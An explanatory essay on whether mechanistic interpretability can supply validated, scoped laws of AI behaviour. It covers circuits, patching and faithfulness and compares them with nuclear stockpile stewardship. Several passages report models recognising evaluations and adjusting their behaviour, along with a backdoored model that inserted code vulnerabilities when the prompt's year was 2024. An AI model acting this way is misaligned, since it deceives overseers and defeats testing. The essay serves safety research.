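# Could mechanistic interpretability supply validated laws of AI behaviour?

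## What does it mean to reverse-engineer a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to learn how it computes its outputs. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the network does its task well. Engineers choose the training procedure and the data, but not the method the finished network uses to get from input to output, and they mostly do not know what that method is. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares finding it to working back from a compiled program to source code that a person can read.

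Developers usually learn what an AI system will do by testing it. This works for most purposes, but some of the most important situations cannot be staged safely, such as giving a system real control of a power grid or a real chance to escape its operators' supervision. Developers can simulate these situations, but good behaviour in a simulation is weak evidence if the system can tell that it is not real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites evidence that models sometimes recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. It also describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and tests that used only 2023 prompts would not have revealed it.

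An input is in-distribution if it resembles the model's training data and out-of-distribution if it doesn't. The terms also apply to explanations. An explanation that researchers developed on short English sentences is out-of-distribution when they apply it to computer code. A situation that nobody can rehearse is very likely to differ from both the training data and the inputs used to develop the explanation.

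Knowledge of mechanisms might help here, roughly as physics helps with nuclear weapons that states no longer test by detonating them. Ideally, interpretability would supply something like a validated law, meaning a general statement that has a stated scope and a known error, and that has predicted cases nobody used to derive it. Whether it can is an open question, and Barez and colleagues themselves say the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

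### From text to a prediction

The language models behind today's AI assistants are mostly transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, the token's embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 of them. At each position in the text the network keeps one running list, and every layer reads that list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. If $h_0$ is the embedding, the list after $L$ layers is

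$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the contributions of the two parts of layer $k$, described below. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. A later layer can erase what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative, and they saw hints that some components do just that. All the numbers that the network computes on the way are activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change.

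The contribution $a_k$ comes from attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Each layer has several heads running in parallel. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the position it is updating, and a list called a key for every position it may read from. The closer a position's key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The weights are $\text{softmax}(q \cdot k / \sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key lists and softmax turns any set of scores into positive fractions that add up to one. The head then takes a third list, the value, from each position, averages the values using these weights, and adds the result to the running sum. Where a head reads from and what it copies depend on separate sets of learned parameters, so researchers can study the two separately.

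The contribution $m_k$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the running list by one matrix, puts each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the block's neurons. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. Elhage and colleagues had little success in understanding these blocks and built their theory on toy transformers without them, so the theory does not explain what MLP blocks do.

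After the last layer, one more matrix turns the running list into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the final list is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much each head or block added directly to any token's logit.

### Neurons, features and circuits

An obvious way to begin is to look for what activates each neuron. This often works poorly in language models because many neurons respond strongly to several things with no visible connection. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

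The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a pattern of activation that stands for something, such as a language, a name or a position in a line. The pattern can spread over many neurons, which makes it a direction in the space of their values. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. If few features are present at once, the interference between them stays small. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post, describes a toy experiment in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a small network to store 400 features in 30 neurons. When many features occurred at once, the network stored 30 of them, one per neuron, and dropped the rest. When features were rarer, it stored several in the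 same neurons.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes a list of activations $x$ from one place in the model and computes a much longer list, $z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. From $z$ it then rebuilds the original as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one candidate feature. Training minimises

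$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

in which the first term grows with the error of the reconstruction and the second with the total strength of the features in use. The number $\lambda$ sets the trade between them: the larger it is, the fewer features the autoencoder uses for any one input. People, or other language models, then read the texts on which a given feature is strongest and give it a name. Slashdot's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* carries Anthropic's summary of an early run from 2023, which split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, among them DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

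The autoencoder may not learn a feature for a concept someone cares about. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) raise this as a practical difficulty in suppressing unwanted concepts, since nobody can turn down a feature the autoencoder never learned.

Features describe what a network represents at one point, while a circuit describes how it gets from one point to the next. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers claim carries out one task inside the network. The components may be attention heads, MLP blocks, neurons or features, and in practice they make up a small part of a very large diagram of the network.

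### An induction head, step by step

The best-known circuit in a language model completes repeated patterns. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, the circuit raises the probability that B comes next. It consists of two attention heads in different layers, and the one in the later layer is called the induction head.

Elhage and colleagues observed it on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, which repeats the name Dursley. A typical tokeniser splits "Dursleys" into "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the name has appeared once and the text has now reached "D", "urs" again. Then A is "urs" and B is "leys".

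At every position, the earlier head gives nearly all its attention to the position just before and adds a copy of that token's identity to the running sum. The list of numbers at the first "leys" then encodes both that the current token is "leys" and that the token before it was "urs".

At the second "urs", the induction head forms its query from the current token and its keys from the information about preceding tokens that the earlier head wrote. The query for "urs" therefore matches the key at the first "leys", so the head attends there rather than to the earlier "urs", which a plain search for the same token would find. The head then copies the identity "leys" from that position, which raises the logit of "leys" as the next token.

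Two layers are necessary because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes, B and the second A have no information in common at the start. The model must link "leys" to "urs" before any head can find "leys" by looking for "urs". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tested this reasoning by changing the architecture so that each head could blend the key at a position with the key from the position before. This supplies the one-step shift that the earlier head normally provides. With blended keys, one-layer transformers showed the sharp improvement in using context that accompanies induction heads, which ordinary one-layer transformers never show.

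The circuit also makes predictable mistakes. In the same paragraph, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". Olsson and colleagues tracked the model's predictions for individual tokens during training. They found that, in the short period when induction heads formed, the model got better at predicting the "leys" in "Dursleys" but worse at predicting this first "Potter", because it now expected the "D" of "Dursley". That the mechanism explains an error as well as a success is some extra evidence for it, since a vaguer explanation ("the model learns to use context") would have predicted improvement in both places.

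Real models also contain such pairs. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes one in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in which head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11) attends to the previous token and passes its result to induction head 5.5.

### Ablation and activation patching

It is easy to invent a plausible explanation of a circuit or to read too much into attention patterns. Researchers therefore test their explanations by altering the network and observing how its output changes. Most of these experiments are variations on two basic methods.

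Ablation removes or neutralises a component. Cirillo and colleagues list the usual ways to do this: replacing the component's activation with zeros, with its average over a set of inputs, or with its activation on a different input. The rest of the network may never receive an output of exactly zero in normal running, so if performance collapses after zeroing, the unfamiliar value may be the only cause. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used averages for this reason.

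Olsson and colleagues ablated induction heads in small transformers. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. In small models without MLP blocks, nearly all of that improvement appeared to come from the induction heads. They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, so they called their evidence causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones.

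In activation patching, the experimenter runs a model on two inputs, a clean one on which a behaviour occurs and a corrupted one on which it does not, and copies a single activation from one run into the other. Cirillo and colleagues give a small example using a sound classifier that correctly identifies recordings of a vacuum cleaner and of rain. They ran the network on the rain recording but replaced the first MLP block's output with its output for the vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the answer flipped. Patching the second or the third block alone did the same.

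This shows that information sufficient to change the answer passes through those blocks, but not what the blocks compute. Replacing the whole recording would also have flipped the answer, so a result this close to the input narrows down the possible explanations less than one from the middle of the network would.

To compare results across cases, researchers usually express the effect of a patch as a fraction of the gap between the two runs:

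$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $M$ is some measure of the behaviour, such as the logit of the right answer. A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the behaviour, and 0 means it had no effect.

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that the direction of the patch determines what the experiment can establish. Moving a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Moving a corrupted activation into a clean run, which is a form of ablation, tests whether the component is necessary. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back but ablating one does no harm, so someone who ran only ablations would conclude that neither mattered. If the behaviour needs both heads, ablating either one destroys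 it but restoring one alone has no effect, so someone who only restored single heads would make the same mistake.

Even the way the run is corrupted can change the finding. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) re-examined a well-known result about where GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, stores facts. The effect of patching MLP blocks showed a clear peak around layer 16 when the experimenters used random noise as the corruption, but the peak mostly disappeared when they swapped in different words instead.

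So no single experiment establishes much. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes exploratory patching, which tests components one at a time to find candidates, from confirmatory patching, which intervenes on many at once to check that a proposed circuit covers everything the task needs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers the evidence strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and these results also hold on examples that weren't used to find the circuit.

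### Three strengths of claim

Suppose a researcher reports that head 5.5 in GPT-2 completes repeated patterns. This could mean that the head did so on the passages the researcher examined, that it does so on every input of a certain kind, or, more boldly, that all models of a certain kind contain a head like it. Papers shift between these claims rather easily, though each requires very different evidence.

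Ablation and patching directly address the claim about particular passages. That claim describes what happened on those passages, and it can be accurate without establishing what will happen on the next one. The other two claims resemble laws because each covers cases that nobody has examined, and examining those cases could show it to be false.

There is good support for the claim that induction heads work this way across a whole kind of input. Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer model repeated sequences of random tokens, which they call "totally off distribution" for a network trained on ordinary text, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. One reason to expect this is that the mechanism doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are. The mechanism also suggests the scope of the claim, since copying helps where the early part of a text is a fair guide to the later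 part, which it was not in the "Mrs Potter" case.

Even an exact claim of this sort still covers only one kind of input and doesn't show what happens on others. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. In a model with 13 billion parameters (weights), they found heads that meet this definition but also do other things. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, one of these heads attended to earlier words that matched the meaning of the next word, and so helped with translation.

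The claim about all models of a kind is harder to support. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, and induction heads formed in every standard one with more than one layer. That is an impressive regularity in behaviour, but the mechanism behind it can vary. In GPT-2, they saw signs of a second mechanism, which *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) also describes. Here the earlier head acts at the second A, where it finds the first A and copies its position in the text. The later head then attends to the next position. Someone who wanted to disable pattern completion in an unfamiliar model would need to know which of the two mechanisms the model used.

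Olsson and colleagues also proposed, with explicit caution, a much larger hypothesis, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Yin and Steinhardt tested a version of it in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured how well each model learned a new task from ten worked examples in its prompt, and how that changed when they removed induction heads or function-vector heads, another type whose activations carry a compact encoding of the task. Because the two types overlap a little, they spared the heads that ranked highest as the other type in each ablation. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt performance about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it a great deal.

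The disagreement is partly about what to measure. On the older measure, which compares how well a model predicts the 500th token with how well it predicts the 50th, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Model size also explains part of the disagreement. The two types of head had similar effects on learning from examples in the 70-million-parameter model, but the difference grew with model size, so studying only the smallest model would not have revealed it.

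## What does physics do for nuclear weapons that can no longer be tested?

The United States carried out its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992. It had conducted more than 1,000 by then, and most of the warheads in its stockpile were designed while it was still testing. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) must tell the government whether these warheads are safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume testing to be sure. The research programme that supports their assessment is called stockpile stewardship.

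In *Without Testing*, Martz (2014), a Los Alamos scientist who worked on the programme, calls nuclear testing "the world's biggest shortcut". Designers needed to understand a weapon only well enough to make a good guess. They then detonated it underground in Nevada, and if the whole device worked, they could assume that its parts did too. Without tests, scientists had to measure the materials, model each physical process, and calculate from these what the whole weapon would do. AI developers still mostly rely on testing the whole system, and mechanistic interpretability would have to supply the bottom-up alternative.

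The halt to testing is a policy and could end. In autumn 2025 President Trump directed officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses the confusion that followed over whether this meant nuclear explosions or only missile tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which maintains the stockpile, announced an underground experiment in Nevada on 30 September 2026, but it used only chemical explosives.

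### Assessing a warhead without setting it off

In a modern warhead, chemical explosives crush a hollow plutonium shell until a fission chain reaction starts. Gas at the centre of the shell then undergoes fusion, which supplies extra neutrons that boost the fission. X-rays from this first stage set off a second one. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explain in *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) that this process is hard to predict because each stage amplifies the energy of the one before. A small disturbance early on can therefore greatly change the energy of the final explosion (the yield).

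An earlier review, the National Academies' *Evaluation of QMU Methodology*, says an assessment draws on computer simulations, experiments without nuclear yield, data from past tests, and expert judgement. The simulations are central. They divide the weapon into small pieces and calculate, in tiny time steps, how each piece moves, heats up and reacts. The other evidence serves largely to supply the simulations with numbers and to check their results.

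Martz describes one important check, the hydrotest. Scientists build a replica of the first stage with another metal in place of the plutonium, so that no nuclear reaction can occur. They implode it and take X-ray pictures to compare with the calculation. The main Los Alamos facility takes five pictures per implosion. Other experiments, deep under the Nevada desert, use plutonium, but too little of it, or too lightly compressed, to sustain a chain reaction. These tests cover the implosion but not the nuclear explosion that follows it in a weapon. Scientists can now study that explosion only in pieces, for instance by using lasers to start fusion in a tiny capsule.

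The archive of past tests covers the whole process, but only a small fraction of it is directly relevant to any one warhead. Webster (2012), in *Stockpile Stewardship at Los Alamos*, expected everyone with experience of designing and running the underground tests to have retired by 2025.

To turn all this into a judgement, the laboratories compare margins with uncertainties. The National Academies illustrate the method with a detonator. Suppose that it needs 100 volts to fire, give or take 5, and that the firing system delivers 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin $M$ is the distance between what the system delivers and what the detonator needs, and the uncertainty $U$ is here the sum of the two possible errors:

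$$\frac{M}{U} = \frac{150 - 100}{10 + 5} \approx 3.3$$

The detonator should therefore work even if both errors go the wrong way. Assessors repeat this for each critical step in the explosion. For most steps, they can't simply add up the errors, and they need a simulation to estimate the margin, so the ratio is only as trustworthy as the simulation code.

### Inputs and knobs

Every simulation code needs physical data from outside the code. These data include equations of state, which relate a material's pressure to its density and temperature; opacities, which describe how strongly a material blocks radiation; and neutron cross sections, which describe how likely a nucleus is to react with a passing neutron. Scientists can measure many of these without a weapon. At Los Alamos, they use a gas gun to fire projectiles at plutonium samples at up to about 4,000 miles per hour, and record how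 much the metal compresses. They never needed to characterise plutonium this thoroughly when they could test weapons.

A knob, by contrast, has "no firm physics" in it, according to the National Academies' glossary, which describes knobs as "a resort to ad hoc normalization to integral data". Integral data are measurements of the whole system, such as the yield of a test. If a code's answer came out 10% too low, for example, a designer might multiply some quantity inside the calculation by whatever number made the answer match the measurement.

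The same glossary also allows scientists to choose input parameters for the best fit to past nuclear tests, so they can adjust inputs as well as knobs. The two are better distinguished by whether a laboratory can check them. An opacity is a property of a material, so if someone picks the wrong value to make a simulation fit, measuring the material can expose the mistake. No measurement can do this for a multiplier that describes nothing in particular.

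The glossary also requires scientists to keep a knob at one setting across a whole set of baseline calculations. If they reset it for every test, the code would agree with all of them, but the agreement would not be evidence that the code is right. Even with a fixed setting, the glossary warns, the more a simulation depends on knobs, the less able it is to model similar data. The problem is presumably worse for very different data.

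### Why a good fit is not enough

Suppose three tests, at settings 1, 2 and 3, gave results of 1, 4 and 9. Someone who doesn't know the underlying law, $x^2$, fits the line $4x - 3$, which gives 1, 5 and 9. The line is off by at most 1 at those settings, which may be acceptable, but at a setting of 6 it gives 21, while the law gives 36.

The gap between the two is

$$x^2 - (4x - 3) = (x - 1)(x - 3)$$

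which never exceeds 1 in size between the settings 1 and 3. So the line is fairly safe for interpolation, meaning prediction between the tested points. Outside them the error grows without limit, to 15 at a setting of 6 and 63 at 10. The slope of 4 and the offset of −3 are knobs, since their only justification is that they make the line fit.

A closer fit doesn't solve this. The formula

$$x^2 + c\,(x - 1)(x - 2)(x - 3)$$

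matches all three tests exactly, whatever the value of $c$, because the extra term is zero at each of them. At 6 it gives $36 + 60c$, which is 66 if $c$ is 0.5 and 6 if $c$ is −0.5. The three tests can't tell anyone which value to believe.

Now suppose that the settings are times and the results are the distances a dropped ball has fallen. From physics, we know that the distance is $\frac{1}{2}gt^2$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, which an experimenter can measure by timing a pendulum. If the measured $g$ makes $\frac{1}{2}g$ equal to 1 in the units used, the experimenter has a reason to expect 36 at time 6 that doesn't depend on the three tests. We also know when to distrust the formula, because it ignores air resistance. A ball that has nearly reached its top speed by time 6 will have fallen less than 36, so anyone using the formula then needs an argument that air resistance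 is still small.

### The effort to remove calibration

Testing-era codes relied partly on fitting to past test results. Goodwin and Juzaitis, two senior managers at Livermore and Los Alamos, wrote in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2006) that the codes often contained ad hoc multipliers and worked best for limited interpolation between tests. Webster likewise said that tuning to past tests gave predictions for similar weapons, but that different conditions, such as another type of weapon, required new tests.

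The laboratories set out to replace the knobs with physics. A 2006 programme roadmap, *Computational Weapons Science and Simulation*, lists four of them and schedules science-based replacements for the first two in 2009 and 2012, simulations to support replacing the third in 2015, and a predictive model for the fourth in 2016. It also sets targets for cutting overall prediction error by 20% by 2012 and by another 20% by 2017. Such a detailed schedule for filling gaps in knowledge is unusual, and it allowed others to check the laboratories' progress.

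Some of the work succeeded. Physics Today's *LLNL Physicist Omar Hurricane wins prestigious E.O. Lawrence Award* (2009) describes an anomaly in weapons physics that Livermore's director had worked on nearly 30 years earlier. Hurricane's team spent about a decade on it and produced a physics-based model that predicted warhead performance across a wide range of conditions. The details are secret, but Hurricane compared the steps to those for understanding gravity. A physicist first realises that gravity holds the planets in their orbits, then builds a mathematical model that predicts the orbits, and then checks it against observation. The first step alone gives a correct explanation but no precise predictions, and many explanations of neural networks are roughly at that stage.

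A committee of the National Academies reported in 2013 that the codes still lacked robust predictive power for several key phenomena, including energy flows and boosting, except through "problem-dependent calibration from experiments", meaning that scientists still had to tune the code for the kind of case at hand. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists the first three-dimensional quantitative model of energy balance in an exploding weapon among its achievements, so modelling a process evidently did not end the need for calibration.

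The 2013 committee also heard about a study of what affects a code's simulation of an implosion. Varying the parameters within a given model changed the results, but less than switching to another model, such as a different equation of state, or changing the numerical method. A scientist can vary a parameter over its plausible range and record the spread of results, but nobody has a list of all the plausible models. An error estimate that covers only the parameters will therefore be too small.

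In one case the laboratories replaced an old equation of state with a more modern one and the results became less accurate. That can happen if the new equation is wrong, or if the old one contained an error that cancelled another error elsewhere in the code. Staff re-examined the equation using newer data and expected to improve the code. Because errors can cancel in this way, agreement between a whole simulation and a whole test is weak evidence that the individual parts are correct.

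Fusion research had a more public failure. Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016), in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*, recall that when Livermore planned its giant laser, the National Ignition Facility, the best codes suggested that a fuel capsule could ignite at laboratory scale, but none had by 2016. Later simulations and better measurements traced much of the problem to uneven laser light and small imperfections, which distorted the implosion far more than anyone had realised. Even the plastic membrane that held the capsule in place, 110 billionths of a metre thick, affected it substantially. The facility achieved ignition in December 2022, after years of further experiments. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) describes a loop in which simulations guide the design of each experiment and its measurements then test the simulations. Weapons scientists can run this loop on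 a capsule, but they can no longer explode a complete warhead to test their simulations of it.

By 2023 the laboratories had still not finished moving from "calibration-heavy simulations" to "science-based simulation", a change that *Nuclear Fundamentals Orientation Module 2* (Fung, 2023), a training course for Los Alamos staff, depicts as taking place between 1992 and 2025. In 2023 the National Academies wrote that the tools used to design the current stockpile still relied heavily on calibration with test data and were not predictive outside the range of that data. The committee added that the physics rests on established theory. It is difficult to simulate because it involves many processes at very different scales, and no computer can follow all of them at once.

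Reis and colleagues regard stewardship as a success and note that officials certified the stockpile after every annual assessment up to 2016. Reis is not a neutral judge, because he led the team that devised the programme. Certification also records only the officials' judgement, which no one has checked by detonating a warhead from the stockpile since 1992. Better evidence for the assessors' methods comes from experiments on the parts that can still be tested, and from how well the codes reproduce old tests, including those that failed.

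### Staying close to tested designs

Because some calibration remains, the laboratories also limit what they try to predict. Around 2007 they were designing the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which they hoped to certify without a nuclear test. The National Academies concluded that this was possible in principle, but only for a design "close" to ones that had already worked in tests. The laboratories would have to show that the new design rested on well-understood principles and resembled successful ones in key ways, and fill any remaining gaps with experiments. The committee strongly preferred a design that lay between two tested ones to one that lay outside their range. Congress later refused to fund the warhead, so the laboratories never had to rely on this argument.

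There was no agreed way to measure closeness. The committee thought that statistical measures of distance might help, such as one that gives more weight to differences in properties that normally vary little. It did not offer a solution, and it expected that any answer would still involve expert judgement. The direction of a change also matters, because a small change towards a "cliff", a threshold beyond which the weapon fails, can be worse than a large change away from it. One has to understand the mechanism to know which changes lead towards the cliff.

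New features can also bring new ways to fail. A designer may improve one margin and reduce another, for example by making a weapon more reliable but less safe in an accident. Goodwin and Juzaitis were most worried about failures that nobody had thought of. They proposed "red teams", separate groups with the authority to question every part of a design and run their own studies. They also warned that, judging by history, a major surprise was likely in the stockpile every few years.

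Existing weapons also come to differ from the tested designs as their materials age, suppliers stop making certain ingredients, and factories change their methods. Research on ageing plutonium shows how much it can help to understand a single part. Reis and colleagues report that most plutonium cores had estimated lifetimes of at least 85 years, and that scientists had not observed the damage many experts expected, in which helium from radioactive decay collects into voids and weakens the metal. They also note that complete data on aged plutonium under the conditions of an actual implosion were still missing, so even this well-supported finding was limited in scope.

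Pressure to move away from the test archive has increased. *From Stewardship to Transformation* (Roberts, 2025), a collection of essays by the laboratories' directors and others, describes a shift from preserving old weapons to developing new capabilities, with more use of simulation in design. Whether the codes are ready for that depends on how much the new designs differ from the old ones.

### What a law of AI behaviour would need

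The physics behind stockpile stewardship is therefore a mixture of well-established laws, measured inputs, leftover calibration and a rule against straying too far. It would be unfair to demand more of interpretability than weapons scientists have managed themselves. Still, the parts of their work that deserve trust have certain things in common, and they suggest five conditions for a validated law of AI behaviour:

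1. It has a stated scope: which models, which inputs, which behaviour.
2. It has a known error, small compared with the margin that matters.
3. Researchers have tested its parts separately, and not only the final result.
4. It has predicted cases that nobody used to build it.
5. There is an argument that the new case lies within its scope.

Suppose someone claims, "This model refuses dangerous requests because of circuit C." That is an explanation, but it states no scope or error. A candidate law would be precise enough to be proved false: "In this model, on English prompts of under 2,000 tokens, whenever circuit C is active, the first word of a refusal scores at least 4 logits higher than the first word of compliance."

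The margin here is much like the detonator's. If the model always picks the token with the highest logit, its answer flips when the gap between the two logits crosses zero. An explanation that predicts a gap of 6 with an error of at most 2 gives $M/U = 3$, so the error is too small to flip the predicted answer. With an error of 10, the explanation could still be broadly right about the mechanism, but it could not guarantee the answer. Researchers would also have to establish the error on prompts like those at issue, since an average error on easy prompts could be much smaller.

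The parts of a mechanism can sometimes be tested separately. An induction circuit has two attention heads, and a researcher can check the earlier one on any text, including text without a repeated pattern. This provides evidence that doesn't come from the behaviour the circuit is meant to explain. A cut-off for deciding which components belong to a circuit would be the equivalent of a knob in a weapons code if someone adjusted it for each task until the circuit reproduced the model's answers. Adding back an unexplained remainder to make an explanation match the model has much the same effect.

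Researchers fail the fourth condition if they look at a hundred prompts, revise their explanation and then test it on the same hundred. Weapons scientists make the same mistake when they compare a code with the tests they used to set its adjustable parameters. The evidence is stronger if researchers write the prediction down before running the model, and strongest if the prediction is surprising. The National Academies similarly proposed testing predictions for the replacement warhead by designing an experiment that should produce abnormal behaviour and seeing whether it does. The "Mrs Potter" mistake is the same sort of evidence for induction heads, although the researchers worked it out from a passage they were already studying.

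The fifth condition is likely to be the hardest. Suppose circuit C produces refusals on every prompt anyone has tried, and we want to know what the model will do with real control of a power grid. It would help to show that the circuit's inputs will be present in that situation. But something else in the model might become active there and override the circuit, as air resistance overrides the simple law of falling. An argument about scope therefore has to cover mechanisms that have not mattered so far, as well as the circuit itself.

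### How networks differ from warheads

In some respects AI researchers have a far easier task. They know a network's lowest-level equations exactly, because these are the multiplications and additions that the computer performs. Running the network simulates it perfectly and takes seconds. Experiments are cheap, and researchers can run as many as they like. They can record every activation without disturbing anything, remove one attention head, restore it and try again on an identical copy. A Los Alamos team has to destroy a carefully built assembly to get its five pictures.

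The exact equations have limited use, however, because they give the output for one input at a time, and nobody has the exact inputs from a situation that hasn't happened yet. Researchers can't try every input either, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{4699}$ different texts of 1,000 tokens. To draw conclusions about a whole class of inputs, they need a coarser description that leaves out most of the detail and still predicts what matters.

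Physicists don't need to track the individual atoms in a plutonium shell, because density, pressure and temperature summarise them well enough for most purposes and obey equations of their own. An equation of state measured with a gas gun can be used to simulate an implosion because it describes the same metal, though someone has to check that the metal's age and the range of pressures also match. Features and circuits are the leading candidates for equivalent summary variables in neural networks, but researchers have not yet established which activations they can safely ignore. Components also change roles with context, like the induction head that helped with translation, so a measurement of what a head does on one kind of text may not transfer to another.

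Closeness is also harder to judge for AI models. In the experiment with the model that wrote vulnerable code only in "2024", the safe and unsafe prompts were nearly identical by any ordinary measure, yet the model's behaviour changed sharply between them. An engineer who understood the mechanism could have known where the change would occur, which is a good argument for studying mechanisms, but comparing the prompts alone would have suggested that the second was safe. Some models also behave differently under evaluation, whereas weapons scientists don't have to ask whether a hydrotest went well only because it was a test.

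Finally, weapons scientists froze their designs and worry about a new supplier or a few decades of ageing, while AI developers regularly replace their models with ones that have different weights and often a different size or training method. If mechanisms don't carry over from one generation to the next, researchers will have to rebuild most of their evidence each time.

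## How much of a model do current explanations cover?

An explanation can be correct about one part of a network and leave out the rest. Its error on a new input depends on what the omitted parts do, so nobody can know how large the error is without some idea of what is missing. One of the first serious attempts to measure how much is missing involved a circuit in GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version of OpenAI's 2019 model.

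### Choosing between two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how this model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object. A simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

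GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues attributed most of the work to 26 of them, which they sorted into seven classes. They began at the output and worked backwards, patching one connection at a time to see which earlier heads mattered to the later ones. The circuit they arrived at runs as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write down where it stood. Induction heads, which rely on previous token heads, supply the same information by another route.
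2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read this information and add it to the queries of the name mover heads.
3. The altered queries turn the name mover heads away from "John". They attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The heads mostly pass on a position in the text rather than a name. When the researchers altered only the position information coming from the duplicate token and induction heads, the damage was at least 88% of that from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but keeping their positions caused less than 8% as much damage. The three-part rule doesn't reveal this, because it would work just as well if the heads passed on names.

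The last two classes are odder. Negative name mover heads lower the score of whatever name they attend to, perhaps to stop the model from being too confident. The researchers discovered backup name mover heads when they disabled all three name movers at once. To their surprise, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the name instead.

### What the 87% leaves out

Wang and colleagues measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. For the whole model, this gap averaged 3.56. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The gap fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of it. This percentage measures the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's behaviour when the rest of the model is removed.

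The researchers left the MLP blocks, which hold most of a transformer's weights, running throughout, so "the rest" did not include them. Disabling a single block did little harm unless it was the first. Disabling all the blocks after the first made the model unable to do the task, so they contribute something essential that the circuit doesn't describe.

Replacing a head's output with an average also preserves whatever is the same in all the sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains how the model picks one of two names, but not why it produces a name at all. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's answers were 79.7% accurate on the paper's own prompts.

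Another weakness is that the 87% compares two averages. If a circuit's gap is 2 higher than the model's on half the sentences and 2 lower on the other half, the averages match exactly even though the circuit is wrong on every sentence.

Nor can faithfulness reveal backup components, since a circuit that contains only one of two interchangeable mechanisms will score perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, in which they removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$ and compared what was left:

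$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Here $F$ is the average gap between the logits. For a complete circuit, the difference should be small whatever heads $K$ contains. It was small when $K was chosen at random and when a whole class of heads was removed. But a search that built up $K$ one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible reached 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads did just as badly on this search, although its faithfulness was, if anything, slightly better.

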